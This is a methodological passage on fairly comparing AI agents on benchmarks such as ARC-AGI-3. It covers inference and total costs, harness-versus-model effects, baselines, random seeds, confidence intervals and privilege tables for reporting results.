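#### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Kapoor and colleagues built the leaderboard to make such comparisons routine. They ran 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, scientific research and customer service, for about $40,000. One evaluation program ran all the agents, logged every model call and converted usage into dollars at September 24, 2025 prices. Most benchmarks used a harness built for that kind of task, and three also used a general-purpose harness.

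The cost patterns are still useful, although the models are now too old for their ranking to matter much. The most expensive run was on the Pareto frontier in only one of the nine benchmarks. On average, less than a third of the models were on it. Gemini 2.0 Flash, at $0.10 per million input tokens, was on it in seven benchmarks, while Claude Opus 4.1, at $15, was on it in one. Flash is therefore good value for somebody with a small budget, but a model can be on the frontier without scoring high.

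The choice of unit also affected which models were on the frontier. When Kapoor and colleagues measured tokens instead of dollars, Opus 4.1 was on the frontier for three of the eight benchmarks it was tested on. Raising the reasoning effort left accuracy the same or lower in 21 of 36 comparisons.

Kapoor and colleagues also report large effects from the harness. On a web-browsing benchmark, GPT-5 in the SeeAct harness cost $171 and Claude Sonnet 4 in the BrowserUse harness cost $1,577, though their scores differed by only two percentage points. The two agents differ in both model and harness, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the ninefold cost difference comes from the harness.

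The comparison between specialised and general harnesses is cleaner because both used the same models. The general harness cost less in 20 of 24 cases. The specialised one was more accurate in 11 of 12 runs on a benchmark of software repairs and in 9 of 12 on one about reproducing research. But the dollar figures don't include the work of building each specialised harness. Bragg and colleagues found a similar trade-off. Their agent Asta v0, which has tools made for science, scored 53.0%, against 44.0% for the best simple ReAct agent, but they say it took much more engineering.

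### GPT-6 Astra's costs by reasoning level

GPT-6 Astra mostly cost less to run on the semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games at higher reasoning settings, even though the model writes more before each move when it reasons more. The table gives ARC Prize's score and cost for each setting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
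| low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| high | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| xhigh | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

In the Provider Adapter, every increase in reasoning effort lowered the cost. The pattern was less regular in the Standard harness, but max was still the cheapest setting, at about half the cost of no reasoning.

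Costs probably fell because games ended sooner. An agent that has learned how a game works wins it in fewer moves, and each move requires another paid call in which the model must process its notes or the conversation so far again. At max effort in the Provider Adapter, Astra took less than half as many actions per level as the median person, on average. ARC Prize gives no such figure for the other settings and doesn't explain the falling costs, so this explanation is an inference. In the Standard harness, the "low" effort setting unexpectedly scored half as much as "none", but with a single run per setting, that could be chance.

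Only two of the twelve runs are on the Pareto frontier, max effort at $17,332 and high effort at $18,817, both in the Provider Adapter. All six Standard runs cost more than the most expensive Provider Adapter run. Low effort cost about $4,000 more than max and scored slightly lower. Evaluators therefore have to run several effort settings and measure the cost of each, because they can't tell from the names which is cheaper.

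Even the cheapest run cost an average of about $315 for each of the 55 games, roughly 25 times the basic fee for a human tester's attempt.

#### The $10,000 cap

ARC Prize's policy caps the cost of each evaluation run at $10,000 and allows no run on the semi-private games to exceed this. All twelve Astra runs cost more, and one cost almost five times as much. According to a note on its page, the ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard also shows only systems costing less than $10,000. The policy links to the Astra results, so ARC Prize edited it after those runs but kept the cap and stated no exception. It may have waived the rule for Astra, or the wording may be out of date.

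Claude Opus 4.8 also went over earlier in 2026, before Astra did. ARC Prize said then that it would introduce a hard maximum for each game.

Enforcing the $10,000 cap could have lowered the score of Astra's max run in the Provider Adapter from 98.6% to about 56%. If every game had cost the same, the cap would have covered only 31 of the 55 games, and ARC Prize marks unfinished tasks as incorrect. A results table should therefore show each run's spending limit and whether the agent reached it.

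### One graphics processor for nine hours

ARC Prize's contest on Kaggle limits hardware instead of money. Each entry gets one NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 GPU for nine hours to play all the hidden games, with no internet connection. In December 2026, *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reported a score of 75.56 under these limits on Kaggle's public leaderboard, which ranks entries on games that the teams can't see.

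Frieder's agent uses Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open language model with 176 billion parameters. To fit the model on the GPU alongside many simultaneous game sessions, Frieder removed some of its internal parts and stored much of the rest at three bits per number. The agent tests its guesses with short action sequences and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. It doesn't train any weights on the test games.

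At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, nine hours on one GPU cost $18. Astra's best Standard run scored 62.7% and cost about 1,400 times as much. The comparison is rough, because the games may not be the same and Frieder's agent could write and run code, which Astra couldn't in that harness. Still, these differences are far too small to reverse a cost gap of three orders of magnitude, and the gap shows that a good score on these games doesn't require spending thousands of dollars. Newer commercial models don't score far above the contest entries either, at least in the Standard harness. In ARC Prize's December results for that harness, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2%, while the contest winner finished with 72.56%.

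The $18 covers only inference. Frieder also had to compress the model, train a small helper network that speeds up its text generation, and collect records of play for further training. One submission used weights trained with reinforcement learning. The contest doesn't limit any of this preparation, and Frieder attributes the result to many such choices together.

Other entries under the same hardware limit show how much preparation can matter. The first milestone winner scored 1.21. The agent in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* later reached 16.53 with the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Frieder used the same model and GPU, so the jump from 16.53 to 75.56 must come mainly from the software around the model and any further training.

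A hardware limit can also hide large differences in how much computing agents use. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe AlexNot, a symbolic program for the second edition of the ARC puzzles. It scores 13.33% on the public puzzles and needs 30 seconds of ordinary processor time for each. They estimate the cost at $0.000035 per puzzle. That implies a very low rate, about 0.4 cents an hour, but the program would still be extremely cheap at ten times that rate. An earlier version of ARC Prize's leaderboard page valued the contest's computing limit at $50 for 120 puzzles, or 42 cents each. Charging AlexNot for the full allowance would overstate its cost by a factor of about 12,000.

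On the contest hardware, AlexNot runs on all 240 hidden puzzles in under five minutes. Under a hardware limit, teams can use the leftover time without penalty. Case and Danger used it to run the previous year's winning neural network as well, and the combination scored 31.53%.

### Extra computing for a frozen network

A reinforcement-learning agent with frozen weights can still vary how much computing it uses. If it has a simulator, it can use its network to suggest promising moves, play them forward, and choose the one that turns out best. Evaluators often treat extra thinking time as something only language models can use, and give the frozen agent a single row in the results table, with a single cost.

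DeepMind's board-game programs use computation during the game to search for good moves. In its 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero, the predecessor of AlphaZero, DeepMind reported an Elo rating of 5,185 for the full program and 3,055 for the same network choosing moves without search. A player with a 400-point Elo lead wins about ten games for every loss, so the network alone would almost never beat the full program. Because both used the same weights, the whole difference came from computation during the game.

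In the invented dungeon benchmark, the reinforcement-learning agent R costs $0.001 per attempt. It could simulate a thousand attempts' worth of moves while planning one and still cost about $1, a quarter of the language model L's cost. Whether this search would raise R's 55% score depends on the game, and the evaluator would have to declare the simulator as a privilege. Testing L at six effort settings and R at one gives L six chances to reach the frontier, so the evaluator should also plot R's scores at different amounts of search.

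### Total cost

Inference cost favours agents whose builders did the expensive work earlier. To include that work, an evaluator can use

total cost = design + training + n × inference cost

where n is the number of attempts. This is the life-cycle sum from Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, with the one-time cost split in two and every use costing the same.

In the dungeon example, L costs nothing to prepare and $4 per attempt. R costs $2,000 to train and $0.001 per attempt, so the two totals are equal after about 500 first attempts (2,000 + 0.001n = 4n). The symbolic program S took 150 hours at $80 an hour, or $12,000, and costs almost nothing to run. It becomes cheaper than L after 3,000 first attempts.

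The meta-learning agent M needs several attempts at a level to perform well, so it makes more sense to count levels than attempts. Five attempts at a level cost $20 with L and $0.05 with M. Including M's $6,000 of training, the total costs are equal when 6,000 + 0.05m = 20m, where m is the number of levels. M is cheaper from the 301st level onwards.

These break-even points compare only costs, but the agents also solve different numbers of levels. The next table includes first-attempt scores and shows which agents are on the frontier.

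| First attempts | R (55%) | M (40%) | L (65%) | S (72%) | On the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $2,000 | $6,001 | $400 | $12,000 | L, S |
| 1,000 | $2,001 | $6,010 | $4,000 | $12,000 | R, L, S |
| 10,000 | $2,010 | $6,100 | $40,000 | $12,000 | R, S |

The frontier depends on how many attempts the agents will make. L is the cheapest agent for 100 attempts, but for 10,000 there is no reason to use it, because S solves more levels and costs less. M is never on the frontier here because the agents are scored on their first attempts, which are the wrong test for M. If they instead make five attempts at each of 1,000 levels and are scored on the fifth, all four are on the frontier.

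Mixing two agents at random doesn't average their total costs, because a user who sends half the levels to R and half to S still has to pay for all of R's training and all of S's design. When these one-time costs are large, it is safer to compare only the agents themselves and leave out the straight lines between them.

A cheaper agent can also be the wrong choice. Over many attempts, L solves ten more levels per hundred than R. A hundred attempts with L cost about $400, so each extra level costs about $40. If S isn't available and a solved level is worth more than $40 to the user, L is still the better choice long after R has become cheaper.

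Break-even points shift when prices or tasks change. If L's price fell by 80%, as o3's did, R would need about 2,500 first attempts to catch up and S would need 15,000. If the task's rules changed and S needed another 50 hours of work, that would add $4,000, the price of 1,000 more attempts by L. Listing L's preparation cost as zero also leaves out the time spent writing and testing prompts. Ten hours of that work at the same wage would add $800 and lower the break-even point with R to about 300 attempts.

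### Pretraining that somebody else paid for

The largest omission from L's total is the pretraining of its underlying model. ARC Prize also leaves out pretraining. It limits the running costs of each community entry it verifies to $10,000, but it doesn't limit the computing or money that went into any pretrained model the entry uses.

A buyer comparing agents should leave out the cost of pretraining. The developer has already spent that money, and one more customer doesn't increase it. If the developer charges enough to recover its costs, the API price already includes a share of pretraining, and adding it again would count it twice. There is also no natural way to calculate each call's share. If a model cost $100 million to train, the share is one cent per call over ten billion calls, but $10 per call over ten million. It depends on how popular the model is, which has nothing to do with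 how well the agent works.

The case for including the cost of pretraining is strongest when comparing methods of learning. R's total includes all its training, so a total for L that starts after pretraining would omit training that somebody else paid for. Builders could also make any method look cheaper by moving work from the test into pretraining. Open models make the problem worse, because a provider that hosts one may charge only for running it, in which case the price includes nothing for its training.

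Evaluators have to apply whichever answer they choose to every family. If R's builders released its weights for free, the next user would pay nothing for its training either. AutoAscend's code is public, so someone using it to play NetHack can leave out its programmers' time for the same reason. The dungeon table gives the cost to a user who can rent L but has to commission the other three, which is a sensible basis for the studio's decision. To compare the methods themselves, the evaluator would have to count what everyone spent on all four agents, and write "unknown" in L's row if the developer won't disclose its spending.

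## Running a controlled comparison across agent families

An evaluator who has to write "unknown" for L's pretraining can't give the other agents the same amount. Many other differences between agent families can't be equalized either. Removing L's pretraining would leave nothing to test, S can't use two million practice steps, and R can't read a rulebook. A comparison across families therefore can't be equal in every respect, but it can be controlled if the evaluator decides in advance which differences to remove, which to study and which to leave alone.

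### The procedure

1. Fix the question in one sentence, along with the score that will answer it.
2. List each agent's privileges, both in preparation and in the test.
3. Equalise the privileges that every agent can use.
4. Vary on purpose the ones most likely to change the ranking.
5. Report the rest as unmatched, and say which agent each one favours.

For the invented dungeon benchmark, the question might be which of the four agents solves the most unseen levels on its fifth attempt. The plan could then look like this.

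| Privilege | Treatment | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Levels, attempts, actions per attempt | Equalise | The same 100 unseen levels, five attempts and one limit on actions |
| View of the level | Equalise | The same map for everyone, converted to text for L |
| Memory between attempts | Vary | M and L play once with memory kept and once with it wiped |
| Knowledge of the rules | Vary | All four play under the original rules and the changed ones |
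| Pretraining, training steps, programmer's expertise | Report as unmatched | Whatever is known about each agent |

The limit on actions matters because attempts can differ greatly in length. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that spends 9,999 steps mapping a maze on its first attempt, while another finds the goal by chance in 100. On the second attempt, the agent that mapped the maze seems to learn much faster, but it has had about 100 times as much practice.

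Varying privileges is expensive, so most evaluators can afford to vary only one or two. At $4 an attempt, L costs $2,000 for each condition. Testing two memory settings under two sets of rules therefore costs $8,000, and running all of them five times costs $40,000.

Agents also need equal tuning, since it's easy to adjust a favourite ten times and run its rival with the default settings. Patterson and colleagues recommend choosing each algorithm's settings in one set of runs and comparing the algorithms in another. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) equalises development time. It gives coding agents 12 or 24 hours, depending on the subject, to build another agent, which is then scored on a hidden test.

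The result is still useful when some privileges are left unmatched. If they all favour the losing agent, the winner's lead is, if anything, an underestimate. If they favour the winner, the evaluator can still say that the winner, with its privileges included, did better on these tasks.

### A grid of models and harnesses

An evaluator who deliberately varies two things runs every combination of them. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) say in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that the smallest valid design for separating a model's contribution from its harness's is two models, each run in the same two harnesses. The scores in this grid are invented.

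| | Plain harness | Tuned harness | Gain from the harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 10% | 40% | 30 points |
| Strong model | 50% | 55% | 5 points |
| Gain from the model | 40 points | 15 points | |

The strong model in the tuned harness scores 45 points higher than the weak model in the plain one. Tuning the harness first adds 30 points and then switching models adds 15, whereas switching models first adds 40 and then tuning the harness adds 5. The two improvements overlap, probably because the strong model already does some of what the tuned harness does for the weak one.

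A common compromise is to average each component's contribution over the two orders. The harness is then credited with (30 + 5)/2 = 17.5 points and the model with (40 + 15)/2 = 27.5, which add up to 45. These averages are *Shapley values*, which are used in game theory to divide a joint gain among the players who produced it.

Another method splits the variation among the four scores into parts due to the model, the harness and their *interaction*, which depends on the specific combination of the two. In this grid the model accounts for 62%, the harness for 25% and the interaction for 13%. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of agents on medical tasks, includes the interaction in the "harness share", which would make that share 38% here.

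| Method | Harness's share |
|---|---|
| Tune the harness first | 67% |
| Change the model first | 11% |
| Average the two orders | 39% |
| Split the variation, harness alone | 25% |
| Split the variation, harness plus interaction | 38% |

"The share due to the harness" therefore has no single value, even when the four scores are exact. Reporting all four scores avoids the problem.

The average gain of 17.5 points also matches neither model's gain. Someone who already has the strong model and is deciding whether to pay for the tuned harness should expect a gain of 5 points. The average depends on which models are in the grid. If a middling model that goes from 45% to 52% replaced the weak one, the harness's average gain would fall to 6 points.

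The same thing happens in real experiments. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) tested models as replacements for parts of an agent and found that the Shapley values changed with the choice of default model. In the reasoning part, 92% of pairs of candidate models kept their order, but in the reflection part only 58% did, close to the 50% expected by chance. In *Agents that Matter* (2026), a study of systems made of several agents, the agent that got the most credit depended on whether the experimenters removed each agent, gave it another model or improved its prompt.

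The grid grows quickly with more than two parts. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) ran all 32 combinations of five harness components with a small model. On a set of 100 maths problems, the best combination had three components and scored 43%, while all five together scored 24%. Adding planning lowered the score on average. Comparing only the full harness with an empty one would have missed these effects.

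### Conflicting results from real grids

Zhang and colleagues ran three models in three harnesses on 100 software-repair tasks, twice each. The harnesses ranged from a bare loop to one with retries, self-checking and rollback.

| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a harness changed the score by at most 5. A different model scored highest in each harness. Zhang and colleagues count six reversals, where two models swap places between two harnesses, out of nine possible comparisons. But three of those six depend on a gap of half a point, which is one attempt out of 200.

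They conclude that for models of similar strength on long tasks, the harness often matters at least as much as the model. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) analyzed public leaderboards and reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 terminal tasks, the model accounted for 88% of the variation in agents' ability, the harness for 8% and the particular pairing of model and harness for 4%.

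The two results are compatible. Zhang and colleagues picked three models with similar scores on a coding leaderboard and deliberately chose three very different harnesses, so the harness was bound to account for most of the variation. Bulut's data include 55 models of very different strength. The share of variation that a factor accounts for depends on which agents are compared.

Bulut also shows how an incomplete grid of models and harnesses can mislead. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs, the harness seemed to account for 38% of the variation. But 93 of the 111 models had run in only one harness, so the data could hardly separate the harness's effect from the model's. Among the 35 runs where models and harnesses overlapped, the harness's share fell to 14%, with an uncertainty range of 2% to 39%. The data are also observational, since teams choose their models and harnesses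 together. Learn2Play Bench and the Holistic Agent Leaderboard avoided that problem by running the same models in several harnesses themselves.

### Harness search against plain retries

A model can also tune a harness automatically, through *harness search*. It reads the records of an agent's failures, rewrites the agent's prompts, tools or memory, tests the new version, and repeats. Zhang and colleagues cite one such search that raised GPT-5.4's score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 77.0%.

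Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, make two complaints about such results. One is that the search gets many attempts at each task, and nobody had compared it with simply retrying the task that many times. They ran this comparison on Terminal-Bench 2.1, giving every method five attempts per task and the same feedback. The agents had no tests to check their work in one condition and could use the benchmark's own tests in the other. The table gives averages over three models.

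| Method | Without tests | With tests, solved within five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five attempts, each revising the last | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| One harness, searched for across all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Harness rewritten separately for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

A single attempt with the original harness scored about 68%. In both conditions, a simple retry method scored highest. Some of the gaps are too small to mean much, but the search for a shared harness scored below both kinds of retry each time. Wang and colleagues switched off the search method's agent for finding ready-made harnesses elsewhere, so their result covers learning from feedback and not the complete method.

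#### Searching and scoring on the same tasks

They also object that earlier studies searched for a harness using feedback from the same tasks they used for the final score. This inflates the gain even if all the harnesses are equally good. Suppose five harnesses each have a 60% chance of solving any task, independently of one another. On 89 tasks, their scores will scatter by about five points and the best of the five will average about 66%, so reporting the best score would credit the search with six points that came from luck.

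The harness can also end up containing answers to specific tasks. When Wang and colleagues let a model rewrite the harness for individual tasks, the model added instructions such as which version of a program to install and how to read a particular dataset. These instructions help only if the same task comes up again.

To test whether improvements carry over to new tasks, the researchers searched for a better harness on 45 tasks, chose the best one on another 10 and scored it on the remaining 34. Its average score on those 34 was 63.2%, the same as the starting harness's. On the search tasks, it had raised the single-attempt score by about two points. A test with 34 tasks could easily miss a gain that small, so this result is better evidence against a large transferable improvement than against any improvement.

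*EvoAgentBench* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern on a larger scale, with 528 training tasks and 267 separate test tasks. It tested three automatic methods for reusing experience in six combinations of model and harness, and no method helped in all six.

#### Where harness search did help

Harness search did much better on games. Wang and colleagues gave every agent up to 2,000 actions in each public ARC-AGI-3 game. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3% with a fixed harness, 59.3% when it could edit its memory, and 77.5% when it could also write its own tools and skills. GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 21.1% to 38.2%.

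Overfitting is less of a concern here because each agent rewrote its harness while playing the game it was scored on. This is test-time learning, so what the agent learns doesn't have to carry over to another game. But the agents' budgets were equal only in game actions. Opus also ran its own tools about 130 times per game, and the limit doesn't count that computation.

### Continual Harness and its baseline

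In *Continual Harness*, Karten and colleagues (2026) tested another agent that rewrites its harness during play. The model saves notes and short Python routines called skills. A separate model call periodically rereads the record of play and corrects the notes and skills. The agent ran once on each of the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games.

| Harness | Score | Cost | Role in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
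| Continual Harness | 20.54% | $774 | Agent under test |
| Hermes | 8.25% | $5,674 | Controlled baseline |
| A-Evolve | 12.30% | $5,300 | Leaderboard reference |
| OpenClaw | 5.20% | $2,912 | Leaderboard reference |

Only the Hermes row is a controlled comparison. Karten and colleagues ran it themselves, with the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the same interface to the games. They rightly present the leaderboard entries as outside reference points. OpenClaw, for example, used Claude Opus 4.7, so we can't tell from its lower score which harness is better.

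Even the controlled pair had different stopping rules. Continual Harness stopped once it had used five times the human number of actions on a level, 5,000 actions in total, or $100. Hermes could take up to 10,000 actions. Hermes completed 70 levels and Continual Harness completed 64. But Hermes took about 15 times as many actions as people on the levels it completed, and a level finished that slowly earns less than half a percent. The looser limit could only have helped Hermes's score, so it doesn't explain the 12-point gap, but it probably explains part of the sevenfold difference in cost.

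Karten and colleagues attribute much of the agent's efficiency to its skills, which produced 62% of its actions. That figure only measures how often the agent used its skills, and the agent may have done nearly as well without them. Running the same harness with skills switched off would show how much they help.

### Baselines

A score of 12% means little unless the reader knows what an agent with no ability would score. Different baselines rule out different explanations for a good score.

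| Baseline | What it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Random play | Any activity at all would score this well |
| A simple script | A few rules of thumb would do as well |
| Plain retries at the same cost | The gain comes from extra attempts |
| Human players | The task is impossible, or the score only looks high |

ARC Prize's 2025 contest showed the value of including simple baselines. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) reports that random search could beat some of the first games without any reasoning. An entry called GuidedRandomAgent, which added a few rules to random play, completed 11 levels of the hidden games, while no entry built around a language model completed more than five. However, it used nearly 40,000 actions, and its efficiency score was only 2.24%. One of the language-model entries completed five levels and scored 8.04%. Results for a random baseline should therefore include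 both levels completed and efficiency, because it can complete many levels inefficiently.

Researchers often build two baselines into the score itself:

normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

Random play then scores 0 and the human reference scores 1. GPT-4 without its notes on Crafter would score below 0, since it earned less reward than random play. For agents that build agents, Lu and colleagues use a bare prompt as the lower reference point and, on software and terminal tasks, an expert-made harness as the upper one.

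#### Human players under other conditions

The human reference depends on who played and how. More than 1,200 people played the preview games online, and persistent players eventually found the shortest possible route through a game. ARC Prize counts only a person's first run, to compare it with an agent's first run. Because someone might have practised anonymously before logging in, ARC Prize did not use the online data to set the standard and planned a controlled study with over 200 participants instead.

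Even a person's true first run differs from an agent's. The person sees a coloured picture, while the agent may receive a grid of numbers. The agent may also have tools, such as the code interpreter that ARC Prize's human testers lacked. An evaluator can remove some of these differences, for instance by giving people a notebook when agents can take notes. The rest belong in the list of unmatched privileges.

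### Seeds and single runs

A *random seed* is the number that starts a program's random-number generator. Two runs with different seeds can end very differently even when everything else is the same, so evaluators repeat runs. The part they repeat depends on the agent family. They have to retrain R and M from scratch, because testing one trained network on more levels doesn't show how the next training run would turn out. L only has to play again, since its replies vary. S may contain no randomness, in which case only new levels can change its score.

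A single run has some value if it covers many tasks. If L solves 65 of 100 levels, the 95% *confidence interval*, a range of plausible values for its true success rate, is about 56% to 74%. When two agents play the same levels, it's better to count the levels that only one of them solved. L's 75% and S's 72% on the fifth attempt could mean that L alone solved 15 levels and S alone solved 12, which is close to the even split expected if the agents were equally good.

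*DeltaScience* (2026), a benchmark of scientific problems, reports a clearer case. Moving one model to another harness raised its score by 11.0 points, and the model did better on 42 tasks and worse on 10. The confidence interval for the gain is 6.7 to 15.4 points, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

Small test sets can make noise look like a real effect. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compared three models in four harnesses on 15 customer-service tasks, one attempt each, and found that one harness tripled the gap between two of the models. With only 15 tasks, the gap probably grew from one task to three.

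Intervals from a single run are also too narrow, because they leave out differences between runs. Bulut predicted the ability of 24 coding-agent runs from other runs with the same model and harness labels, and the 95% intervals contained the result in only 58% of cases. A single run can therefore show that an agent is able to do something at all, or support a claim about a large gap, such as Astra's 36 points between harnesses, but it can't rank agents that are a few points apart.

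### Five seeds and the interquartile mean

Suppose training R with five different seeds gives scores of 46, 48, 51, 55 and 60. The average is 52, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 45 to 59. If two agents each had five seeds and this much scatter, their averages would have to differ by about eight points for the 95% confidence interval of the difference to exclude zero. Five seeds are therefore enough to confirm a 20-point lead, but not to establish or rule out a three-point lead.

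That calculation assumes that scores cluster around the average, which isn't always true. Patterson and colleagues found that about 5% of the networks trained with DQN in one simple environment failed badly. At that rate, the chance of seeing no failures is 77% in five runs and 60% in ten (0.95¹⁰), so most small experiments would overestimate the average and underestimate the spread. In this case, they needed about 20 runs for reliable intervals and 30 for an accurate average.

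Published comparisons had mostly used three to five runs and the median score across games. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, studied how much using so few runs had misled researchers. They trained five published algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games and drew smaller samples from the results. When they used the median, they needed about 25 runs to reliably detect a 25% improvement and 100 runs to detect a 10% one.

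Few researchers have the resources for that, so Agarwal and colleagues recommend the *interquartile mean*. It pools the scores from all games and runs, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. With 26 games and five runs each, that leaves 65 of 130 scores. One game with extremely high scores can't dominate the result, as it can with an ordinary mean, and the uncertainty is much smaller than with the median.

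The confidence interval for the score comes from a *stratified bootstrap*. A program draws a new set of runs at random from the existing ones, separately for each game and with repeats allowed, and recalculates the score. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the recalculated scores forms the interval. This method worked well with ten runs per game, but with three it gave intervals that were too narrow.

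Statistical analysis can't make a comparison fair if the agents are scored by different rules. An algorithm called CURL had appeared to beat an older one, DER, but CURL's published scores used the best result during training instead of the final one. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER by the same rule, it scored far higher than CURL's published results.

The interquartile mean suits a collection of games where some are trivial and others nearly impossible. On a single task, however, Patterson and colleagues point out that it discards the worst quarter of the runs, which may be the ones where the agent failed completely. A studio that plans to train R once and ship it would want to know about those failures. Agarwal and colleagues also recommend plotting the share of runs that exceed each score, which shows the failures alongside the typical result.

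## Reporting the result and reading other people's results

A *privilege table*, which lists the evaluation privileges each agent had, belongs beside the scores. Confidence intervals don't show, for example, that one agent had practised on the test games and another hadn't. Papers often report many of these privileges already, but the details are scattered across the methods section, appendices and code repository, and few readers will collect them before quoting the score.

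### What goes into a privilege table

| Entry | What to write |
|---|---|
| Training data and steps | Practice in the test environment or on similar tasks, including any recorded play or program the agent imitated |
| Pretrained model and version | The dated version and its settings |
| Task-specific code and human hours | What somebody would have to rewrite for another task, prompts included, and how long it took |
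| Tasks the builders saw | Which test tasks, or tasks from the same collection, they could study |
| Environment access | What the agent observes, and whether it can save, restore or simulate, in training and in the test |
| Attempts and memory | How many attempts, what carries over between them, and which one counts |
| Tools | The harness and its version, code execution, search, any second model |
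| Inference cost | The amount, the date of the prices, and any limit the agent reached |
| Test set | Number of tasks, and whether they are public or held out |
| Number of runs | Retrained networks or repeated play, and any runs left out |
| Who ran the test | The tester, and any stake the tester has in the result |

A model's name may not be enough to identify it, because a provider can change the model behind the name. Bragg and colleagues put a dagger beside every model in AstaBench that they couldn't pin to a dated version. Omitted runs also matter, because they may be the ones that went badly. When ARC Prize doesn't publish a result for one of a model's reasoning levels, its policy is to announce the omission and explain it. ARC Prize's staff and board members must also disclose any shares in a lab, advisory roles with it or job offers from it, and take no part in decisions about testing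 that lab.

An empty cell is ambiguous, so it helps to fill it with one of three labels. "None" means the agent didn't have the privilege. "Not reported" means somebody involved in the test could have supplied the fact. "Unknown" means the evaluator tried to find out and couldn't.

### The dungeon agents

Here is the table for the four agents of the invented dungeon benchmark.

| Entry | R (reinforcement learning) | M (meta-learning) | L (language model) | S (symbolic) |
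|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and steps | $2,000 of practice on the original game, steps not reported | $6,000 of training, tasks and steps not reported | Pretraining unknown | None |
| Pretrained model and version | None | None | Not reported | None |
| Task-specific code and human hours | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | 150 hours, amount of code not reported |
| Tasks the builders saw | Not the test levels | Not the test levels | Not the test levels | The original game, but not the test levels |
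| Environment access | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Attempts and memory | Five, nothing learned | Five, learns from earlier attempts at the level | Five, learns from earlier attempts at the level | Five, no gain from earlier ones |
| Tools | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Inference cost per attempt | $0.001 | $0.01 | $4 | Almost nothing |
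| Test set | 100 held-out levels | 100 held-out levels | 100 held-out levels | 100 held-out levels |
| Number of runs | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Who ran the test | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

With the entries filled in, the scores justify these sentences.

| Agent | What its scores justify |
|---|---|
| R | After $2,000 of practice on this game, R solves 55% of new levels on its first attempt and on its fifth. Under changed rules it solves 15%. |
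| M | After $6,000 of training, M solves 40% of new levels on its first attempt and 70% on its fifth. Under changed rules it solves 45% on its fifth. |
| L | With unknown pretraining and at $4 an attempt, L solves 65% of new levels on its first attempt and 75% on its fifth. Under changed rules, which may resemble games it has read about, it solves 50% on its fifth. |
| S | A program that took 150 hours to write solves 72% of new levels of the game it was written for. Under changed rules, and before anyone repairs it, it solves 20%. |

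None of these sentences is about reinforcement learning or symbolic programs in general, because the table describes one example of each.

Environment access is the gap that worries me least in M's row and most in S's. S might, for example, read the whole map from the game's memory while L sees only the lit part of each room.

 S's seven-point lead on the first attempt could then come entirely from what it can see.

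Not knowing the number of runs matters more for some claims than for others. M's rise from 40% to 70% on the same 100 levels is too large to be luck, though another training run might produce a network that improves less. L's rise from 65% to 75% could more easily be luck. If L solved 20 levels on its fifth attempt that it had failed on its first, and failed 10 that it had solved, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten.

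### What existing conventions leave out

Several benchmarks already print some of these entries beside their scores.

| Convention | What it shows | What a reader still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| AstaBench's labels | Whether code and weights are open, whose tools the agent used, cost at frozen prices | Training data, builders' hours, attempts |
| EvoAgentBench's access table | Who sees which training and test information | Pretraining, builders' hours |
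| ARC Prize's two leaderboards | Which scores ARC Prize verified, which set of tasks, usually the cost | Training data, builders' hours, tasks the builders saw |
| ARC Prize's Kaggle contest | Performance on the same hardware and hidden games | Training and human work before the contest run |

AstaBench has four levels of *openness*: open code and weights, open code with a closed model, closed but available through an API, and closed with only a user interface. Its three levels of *tooling* are standard tools, a custom interface to equivalent material, and fully custom tools.

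The tooling label can rule out some explanations for an agent's lead. On a test of finding scientific papers, Asta Paper Finder scored 39.7% and a ReAct agent with GPT-5 scored 26.4%. Paper Finder has the "custom interface" label, which means it searched the same date-limited collection of papers as ReAct, so a better collection can't explain its lead. Asta v0, which leads the whole benchmark by nine points, has the "fully custom" label, so better sources or tools could explain some of that lead. The openness label shows whether outsiders could reproduce a result, but an open agent can have as many advantages as a closed one.

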